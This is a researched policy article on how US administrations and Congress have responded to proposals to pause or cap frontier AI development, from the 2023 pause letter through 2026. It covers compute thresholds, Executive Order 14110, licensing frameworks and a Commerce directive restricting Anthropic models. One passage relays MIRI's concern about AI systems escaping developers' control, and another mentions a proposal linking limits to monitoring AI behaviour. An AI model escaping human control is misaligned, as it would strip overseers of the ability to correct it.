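# United States government positions on pausing or capping frontier AI development

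## What a pause or a cap would restrain, and who speaks for Washington

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build them. A March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier development, and President Biden's administration responded by imposing reporting requirements on developers. By 2026, the heads of some of the companies were also asking for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected one in September 2026. No administration or federal statute has halted or capped frontier development.

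An official can reject a general halt and still pull a single model off the market, and many people in Washington can advocate a pause without the power to bring one about. It helps to establish first what each proposal would restrict, and then what authority each official has.

### Four kinds of restraint

A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing models beyond some level. For example, the March 2023 letter asked laboratories for a six-month halt to training any model more powerful than the strongest of the day. A "moratorium on development" is a pause that a government imposes.

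A cap is a standing upper limit below which developers may continue their work. It can apply to the computing power that goes into a model, to what the model can do, or to how fast capability may grow. A law against any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, for example, would cap computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a recent proposal for a cap on capability from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt "common limits" on how well its models perform by certain measures, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pachocki's proposal is for companies, but a government could set the same kind of limit.

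A release block is narrower because it keeps one model from being released or used but lets its developer go on training others. On 12 June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so an order about access can restrict some work inside the developer.

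Companies can also slow down on their own, which they and their staff came to call pacing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with two hypothetical company disclosures. Research on new capabilities takes 66% of the company's computing power without pacing, but 20% with pacing, when 51% goes to serving customers. The company keeps using its chips and earning revenue from customers, but its next model comes later. The figures Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* include how it divides its computing power, and it expects the figures to shift if companies ever coordinate a slowdown.

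A government can reject a general slowdown and still restrict particular models, as the Trump administration did in the summer of 2026. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's most advanced models offline. In mid-September, the president told journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). These positions are consistent because a slowdown would hold back the whole frontier, whereas the June directive held back two products on national security grounds and left Anthropic's competitors alone. A government could also want a general pause in training without restricting any model already on sale.

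In the US press of 2025, "AI moratorium" usually meant a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have restricted state governments, not AI development, so a politician's vote for or against "the moratorium" is no evidence of their view on pausing AI.

### Training compute, and why early proposals measured it

Any pause or cap needs a threshold, and most early proposals defined it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, which at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 such chips for a year.

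Training compute is attractive as a measure mostly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Regulators would rather set rules by what a model can do, but as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, people often learn that only after training, or even after release. Heim and Koessler add several other advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as the firms that rent out chips can verify it without seeing a company's secrets. It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. It also roughly tracks capability through scaling laws, the regularities by which models trained with more compute make smaller errors in prediction.

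The best-known American compute threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A company that planned to train a model above the threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the model and share its safety test results, but the order did not cap training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations with heavier duties, and it also allows developers to train models above the threshold.

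The scholars who defended such thresholds did so for this modest use. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but thought it too crude to determine by itself what a developer must do about the risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is stricter still, calling compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk that should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A cap would depend much more on the number being right, because a misplaced cap forbids harmless work or permits what it was meant to prevent, while a misplaced reporting threshold leads some companies to file needless paperwork and lets a few models escape notice.

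A compute cap could miss gains in capability in at least two ways. First, developers train a model further after the main run to teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. Heim and Koessler advised leaving this training out of the count, because in 2024 it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run and developers repeat it many times. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made at this stage could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Second, as methods improve, the same capability takes fewer operations, so a fixed cap gradually allows capabilities it once would have blocked.

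Heim and Koessler expected that drift to be gradual, and by the end of 2026 it had gone far enough to matter. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the later training. Another forum member replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. Even so, a cap at 10^26, the 2023 figure, would have let a good part of the 2026 frontier through.

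This is why Pachocki's proposal uses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss reflects what a model has learned, however little compute it took. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes it as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

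### Whose word counts

Statements about AI come out of Washington daily, and they differ enormously in force. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who makes it | What it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken remark | The president or an official | Nothing | With the next remark |
| Speech or bill | A single member of Congress | Nothing, unless it becomes law | A bill lapses with that Congress |
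| Political commitment to another state | The president | Nothing in law | The president drops it |
| Agency order | A department, using powers from a statute | Whoever receives it | The department withdraws it |
| Executive order | The president | Agencies, and others where the law allows | Any later president revokes it |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with Congress | The United States toward the other state | Usually the president withdraws, on the agreement's terms |
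| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The United States toward the other state | In modern practice, the president withdraws |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or Congress over a veto | Everyone it covers | Congress passes another statute |

A president's remarks can indicate what his administration will do next, but they are weak evidence. In September 2026 Trump called the dire warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). By 14 September he insisted that he did not downplay the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

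An agency order can take effect within hours and be withdrawn within weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes a US official confirming that the June directive came from the Commerce Department. The department ended it on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such an order can also be hard to study. The government had not published the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) examined it, so outside lawyers had to work from Anthropic's description.

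Executive orders carry more weight, but they have legal effect only if they rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Richards (2021) explains this in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. Anyone who proposes a pause by executive order therefore has to name the power behind it. The next president can also revoke the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one rule, about telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union, through four presidents. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Order 14110, with its reporting duty, lasted until Trump returned to office in January 2025.

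A statute is much harder to get and much harder to lose. A president who dislikes one needs Congress to repeal it.

Treaties are the hardest international agreements for the United States to make, but they are not especially hard to leave. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which is one reason well over 90% of US international agreements have taken some other form, as Mulligan (2018) notes in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. But Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, counts arms control among the subjects that presidents have traditionally put into treaties, and the Senate has declared that it expects a treaty for any militarily significant limit on US armaments. It is far from clear whether a limit on training AI models would count as one.

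The Constitution does not mention how a treaty ends. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt have mostly withdrawn from treaties on their own. When members of Congress sued over President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that only the president has the power to withdraw.

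An agreement's exit clause may slow a later president's withdrawal more than its legal form does. The Obama administration held that neither the Paris climate agreement nor the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran needed a Senate vote. Paris was a binding executive agreement. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw from it, but its terms prevented him from completing the withdrawal before November 2020. The Obama administration described the Iran deal as a nonbinding political commitment, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

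Many international agreements create US obligations to other countries that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The US government could therefore promise China a halt to large training runs and still lack the means to make private companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop.

### Holding back alone or together

Restraint is unilateral when the United States holds back its own developers regardless of what other countries do, and reciprocal when it does so only if another country, here mainly China, does the same. The June directive and Order 14110 were both unilateral, though the order restrained very little.

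The most familiar American objection is to slowing down unilaterally. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest between the United States and China. If the winner takes all, a country that stops alone concedes the contest. The argument is weaker against a reciprocal pause, since a rival who stops at the same time gains no ground. But it still has some force, because a country that expects to pull further ahead has a reason to continue, and any country may doubt that the other has really stopped.

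Only checking can resolve that doubt, and the choice of measure matters here too. If a frontier model needs an enormous run, inspectors can watch the few places able to host one. The forum post on Anthropic's disclosure draws the worrying inference that smaller clusters may already be enough, or soon will be. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job their chips run. They concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version of their scheme, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That figure applies to companies under audit, and a rival state would first have to agree to admit auditors.

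There is an American precedent for a temporary reciprocal limit that had the backing of Congress but was not a treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on strategic offensive arms, meant to last five years while they negotiated a permanent one. Congress approved it by ordinary legislation, which requires a majority in each chamber and the president's signature.

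## The Biden administration answers the 2023 pause letter, 2023 to January 2025

The first pause debate began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include "all key actors". Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures.

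The institute wanted companies and outside experts to spend the pause, which was to last at least six months, writing shared safety protocols. It set no test for when training could resume and did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, instead referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different criterion because a small model can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so no outsider could have applied either criterion exactly. The FAQs made clear that the pause would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market.

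If companies did not pause quickly, the institute wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". It did not suggest which legal power a government might use or how long the moratorium should last. Its longer-term requests to governments included a dedicated regulator, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and the tracking of highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability". It also endorsed a remark by OpenAI that the most advanced efforts might one day agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute", which would be a kind of cap.

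The Biden administration eventually did some of what was on the longer-term list. It never took up the pause.

### What officials said

On 29 March, Fox News Digital asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about AI, and she referred the question to the National Security Council. The council had not commented on the proposed moratorium more than 24 hours later, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*.

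In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), held the next day, a reporter told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles from October 2022, already dealt with a number of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then quoted a researcher who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in the exchange and neither accepted nor refused a pause, though the reporter never asked her directly whether the president would support one.

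President Biden met his science advisers on 4 April and told them that companies had a responsibility "to make sure their products are safe before making them public" (Biden 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). When a reporter asked if AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He did not mention the letter in his public remarks. The duty he described would let a company train any system as long as it tested the system before release, whereas the institute had asked for a pause in training.

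Defense officials were much blunter, though the first to be asked, General Paul Nakasone, was rather careful. Nakasone, who ran both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, testified to a House subcommittee on 30 March. Representative Matt Gaetz said the United States had paused some of its space work in the 1990s while Russia, China and Iran had not, and asked whether adversaries would follow American companies in pausing AI. Nakasone said he expected adversaries to keep exploiting AI. But when Gaetz asked if a pause would hold back American capabilities, Nakasone said he hadn't thought about it and called it a matter of policy. He also said the United States was ahead of China, but called the position "tenuous".

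By May, defense officials were openly opposing a pause. At a conference in Baltimore on 3 May, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said that he "personally" did not advocate a six-month pause, "because if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) also reports the view of Craig Martell, the department's chief digital and AI officer, that the country would lose its leadership if it paused for six months. Martell was nevertheless "scared to death" of chatbots, mainly because he thought people would trust their fluent answers too readily. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Leaders*, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who directed the agency that runs the military's networks, also told reporters on 3 May that a pause in research would be a mistake.

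Three weeks later, Sherman rejected a pause without describing this as his personal view. On 24 May he told an intelligence conference in St. Louis that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", and answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." Demarest (2023) reports in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* that he thought private companies should not pause either.

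Sherman's statement was the closest the administration came to explicitly refusing a pause. He was responsible for the Pentagon's own information technology, so he could speak for what the military would do but had no say over what OpenAI trained.

He argued against stopping alone, but the institute had asked for a verifiable pause by all the key actors. Sherman also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). He may have been right, but none of these officials publicly considered what the United States should do if China were willing to stop too.

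The White House pursued its own measures. It announced the first on 4 May, the day Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies, as PBS's *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (2023) records. The fact sheet, which CNAS's *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) reprints with comments, promises to "further promote responsible American innovation" and to protect people's rights and safety. Common Dreams reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen responded by asking Biden to call for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI, and Congress to legislate one. The administration did not adopt his proposal, which was milder than the institute's in one respect because it would have stopped releases but not training.

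In July Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, gave the clearest account of the administration's thinking when she told a conference in Utah that regulation was "sort of like having brakes on a car", because good brakes let a driver go faster. Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023) presents this as an answer to people who feared that any rules would let China win the AI race. It also serves as an answer to the institute, because in her view the government should make AI controllable so that development can speed up, and a halt would defeat that purpose.

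Neither Biden nor his press office appears ever to have rejected a moratorium outright. They declined it by doing other things.

### Promises from the companies

The first of these was a set of voluntary commitments, which Biden announced on 21 July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to publish what their systems could and could not do, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

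Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, pointed out that the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already public. These are roughly the models the institute had wanted nobody to train. The White House had accepted that companies would build them and was asking for care at release.

Kahn still found the promises weak. Companies were already keeping many of them, and the government could do little beyond publicly shaming a company that broke them. The text called for testing partly by "independent experts" but did not specify who would choose them. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are public, yet Meta could sign and continue publishing weights because it had promised only to consider the risks first.

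Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, thought the commitments "not nearly up to the task". By September he considered a British summit on AI safety the best remaining chance of slowing development, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, accused those who wrote the letter of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Axios credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, although no laboratory had paused, and noted that the White House had obtained the companies' commitments in the debate that followed.

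### A duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike the July commitments, it had legal force. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens by saying that AI has "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Its most relevant provision here, section 4.2, directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies training, or planning to train, the largest models.

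The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Companies also had to report who held a model's weights. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to disclose where the machines were and how powerful they were. A cluster of that capacity, running perfectly, would reach the general threshold in about 12 days.

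This is close to the tracking of capable systems and computing power that the institute had requested, but with a higher threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so a company could have trained a model with twice GPT-4's compute without having to report it to the government under that threshold.

A company above the threshold did not need a licence or have to wait for a reply to its report. Even if the company's own safety tests went badly, section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop the training or block the release. A cap would have required someone in government to have that power. The reports could, however, have supplied the information a cap depends on, namely who is training large models and where the computers are.

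Biden's order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents steer industry toward national defence needs. One clause lets the president obtain information and require reports from "any person" to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defence.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the order stretched this clause too far. Mehra grants that the wording is broad and that Biden "plausibly" drew on it. But the power to collect information is tied to the purposes of the act. Presidents had mostly used the act to secure tangible goods in a crisis, such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators, whereas AI was not in short supply. The order also cited fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which Mehra thinks have too little to do with national defence. Courts might therefore have asked whether Congress meant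 to hand over a power of such economic and political weight.

The argument about supply is the stronger of the two. The social harms come from the order's opening statements of purpose, whereas section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. That wording was presumably chosen to fit the act. No court had ruled on the order when President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), so it is unknown whether the wording would have satisfied a judge. If a reporting requirement was open to this challenge, an order to stop training under the same act would have been more so.

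In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using this authority to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### Leadership as an aim

The administration was quite willing to slow China's AI development. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked for more money to enforce the controls, saying, "We cannot let China get these chips" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). Two months later she launched a consortium of more than 200 companies and research groups to advise the new AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's centre for testing models. When asked about China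 at the launch, she said the United States had to invest and innovate "so we always lead" (Semafor, *US Commerce Secretary concerned about AI being used to disrupt elections*).

So the department that collected safety reports at home was also trying to hold China back. Officials saw no contradiction. After staff briefed Biden in July 2024, the White House (2024) said it wanted America to lead in both "seizing the promise and managing the risks of AI".

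The national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 turned that ambition into instructions for the agencies. Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Biden told agencies to bring in foreign AI talent, help get data centres and power supplies built, and treat espionage against American AI companies as an intelligence priority. He warned that the country could lose ground to strategic competitors if the government moved too slowly. He also made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for safety testing and told it to seek early, voluntary tests of at least two frontier models.

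A companion framework did prohibit some government uses of AI. For instance, agencies could not remove people from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the prohibitions limited which AI models companies could train.

In his last week in office, Biden went further in speeding up AI development. On 14 January 2025 he signed an order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), that opened federal land to large AI data centres. The stated reason was that building AI at home would help keep powerful future systems out of adversaries' hands.

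### Talking to China

The British summit that Aguirre had hoped for took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promising to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration set no limit on development. Two weeks later, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks about AI.

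Those talks happened once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. American officials had said beforehand that they were not seeking a joint outcome and that US policies to protect American technology were not up for negotiation. Afterwards the White House called the exchange "candid and constructive" and said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions. The two governments discussed a second round later that year, but had not held one by the time Biden left office.

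Biden and Xi did reach one substantive agreement. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was political and included no inspections. The United States gave up little by agreeing, since the framework issued in October had already imposed a similar rule on US agencies. Still, it was the first time the two leaders had publicly accepted the same restriction on AI, and they did so while China was objecting to the chip controls.

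Neither government mentioned a pause or a limit on training compute or capability in its public account of these meetings. The Geneva talks were private, so someone may have raised the idea there. The only restraint on AI development known to have come up was the one the United States was already imposing on China. Beijing wanted it lifted, but Washington had said it would not negotiate over it.

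## Congress weighs a pause and turns to licensing and research, 2023 and 2024

Biden's 2023 order let the government learn about large training runs but gave it no power to stop them. Congress could have created that power by statute. Senators had discussed a pause at two hearings that spring, months before the order, and two Democrats and a Republican had rejected it. Senators then worked on licences for powerful models and research funding, but none of their main proposals became law.

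### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses on 16 May: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and well-known critic of the industry's methods. Near the end, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the pause letter as a call for a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development" and asked each witness whether its signatories were right. The official record is *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

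Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected Hawley's description, saying that the letter covered only systems like GPT-5 and left all other research alone. When Hawley pressed him on whether he endorsed the six months, Marcus answered that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment instead, under which no company could release a system to something like 100 million people until outsiders had reviewed the case for its safety.

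Altman thought "the frame of the letter" was wrong. OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. It was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start within the next six months. By his account, the pause would therefore have had very little effect on OpenAI, at least on its plans for GPT-5. He objected to a pause of fixed length because nobody knew what would happen after the six months. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. He expected that developers would at some point find something they did not understand and would need to pause, but he saw no such reason yet.

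Altman's alternative could be stricter than the letter's six-month pause, because a developer that cannot meet a standard for training would have to wait until it can, even if that takes longer than six months.

Montgomery wanted to use the time to work on ethics and responsible technology "as opposed to pausing development". Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people write safety protocols, and she replied that she wasn't sure how practical one was. His question was the closest any senator at the hearing came to arguing for a pause, though he never said he favoured one. He then raised the idea of a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company, because he thought regulatory agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate.

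Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the Democratic chairman, then warned that the rest of the world would not pause and that adversaries were moving ahead. He wanted safeguards, but "a flat stop sign" would worry him very much. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "There will be no pause," and added that no existing body could enforce one. Marcus, who had signed to draw attention to the problems, agreed that a pause was unrealistic.

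Congress could do little by itself about Blumenthal's objection, since it does not control what other countries build, but it could address Booker's by creating an enforcement body.

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had already made Blumenthal's argument on 19 April in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought pausing while near-peer competitors leapt ahead was a greater risk than the one the letter described. All three witnesses agreed. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days". Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, which works on the cybersecurity of weapons systems, called a pause impracticable.

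The third witness, Jason Matheny, ran RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. He thought it "close to impossible" to negotiate an international pause that anyone could verify, and he was unsure that democracies would use the time well. But he also saw an argument for a pause, which was that American laboratories needed to improve their security before adversaries stole their models. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters, which Biden did six months later. He also suggested research on controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from training a large model without security safeguards. If such controls worked, they might provide some of the verification he thought a pause would lack.

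### Licences to build and licences to release

At the May hearing, senators were much more enthusiastic about licences. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, comparing AI to nuclear power. Graham said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, and he wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences for AI tools. Altman agreed, and when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses for specific reforms, he first proposed a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities".

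Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where Congress should draw the line. Altman said a threshold based on training compute would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents.

A licence can restrict training or release. If a developer needs one before training, the licensing threshold works as a cap that the government can lift for one company at a time. If a developer needs one only before release, the government can keep a model off the market, but the developer may still build it and use it internally. Altman had suggested requirements for both development and release, and the senators at the hearing mostly did not distinguish between the two.

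Some senators and witnesses had concerns about licensing or a new agency. Montgomery thought some tools might need licences but opposed a new agency. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not see how a licensing scheme would cover such a vast field. Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Marcus feared that big companies would come to control the regulator while the cost of complying kept small ones out. Altman worried that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress.

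Blumenthal and Hawley nevertheless put licensing first in the framework for AI legislation they published in early September 2023. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, lists the framework's five parts as licensing under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have had to register with the oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could have audited licence applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The framework also included the right to sue that Hawley had wanted.

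Of the senators' proposals, this came closest to a cap, since a body that can refuse a developer a licence can presumably keep it from building the models in question. But the two senators named no level of compute or capability that would trigger a refusal, so the proposal only loosely resembled a cap. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year after the announcement, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as neither enacted nor final. The pair did not introduce a bill on testing advanced models until 2025.

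### The Romney framework

On 16 April 2024, two Republicans, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, published a narrower plan with the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and the independent Angus King of Maine. It dealt only with extreme risks, by which they meant AI helping people with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations. A model above it would have counted as a frontier model if it was general-purpose or its developer intended it for one of the four dangerous fields. The senators wanted rules at three stages. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have had to vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before starting a training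 run, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Before release, they would have had to pass an evaluation and obtain a licence.

The licences would have come in tiers. A developer might be allowed to publish a low-risk model for anyone to download, but to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. Evaluators could have considered only the safeguards against the four risks, so they could not have refused a licence because a model was biased or likely to eliminate jobs.

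Of the four kinds of restraint, this is closest to a release block, with the burden of proof reversed. Every frontier model would have needed permission to enter the market, so the government would not have had to order a dangerous one off it. Developers would have had to give notice of a training run and follow the safety rules, but they would not have needed a licence to begin.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could escape human control. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but urged them to look beyond misuse to systems that well-meaning developers cannot control. A licence for release would do little about a model that was already dangerous inside the laboratory. Altman had acknowledged the same possibility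 when he told Hawley that OpenAI might one day worry about creating something dangerous during training.

Romney presented the framework as a starting point for discussion, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, and the four senators invited comments until 17 May. They turned it into a bill eight months later, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, to review frontier models before deployment. AGORA summarises the bill as prohibiting the deployment of risky models. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but would have required the commerce secretary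 to recommend any needed changes at least every two years. Altman had told Ossoff that a compute threshold would need such adjustments.

### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had more say than any of these senators over what reached the Senate floor, and he initially put innovation first. On 21 June 2023 he presented the SAFE Innovation framework, which stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. "Innovation must be our north star," he said, according to the text in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued for guardrails partly because people who thought AI was unsafe might bring innovation to a halt.

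He also responded to those who feared AI enough to want to "turn back", saying it was not that simple because the AI revolution would happen with or without the United States. He did not discuss a temporary halt, which is a more modest request.

The framework contained no legislative text, as Good Morning America (2023) reported, and would have required nothing of developers. Schumer's second proposal was a series of "AI Insight Forums" that would bring together developers, critics, workers and scientists. He thought ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, were too slow for AI. One of the ten planned subjects for the forums was "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

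Schumer hosted the first forum that September with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds, who had rejected a pause in April. The press and public could not attend. After the second forum, on innovation, Schumer told the Senate that everyone had agreed government must be involved in AI, according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. That agreement was so broad that it could include both people who wanted research grants and people who wanted a moratorium.

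The four senators published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. They also encouraged Senate committees to work out when the government should require testing of frontier models before release. The roadmap contained none of the four kinds of restraint, though a committee that followed this suggestion could have produced something like a release block.

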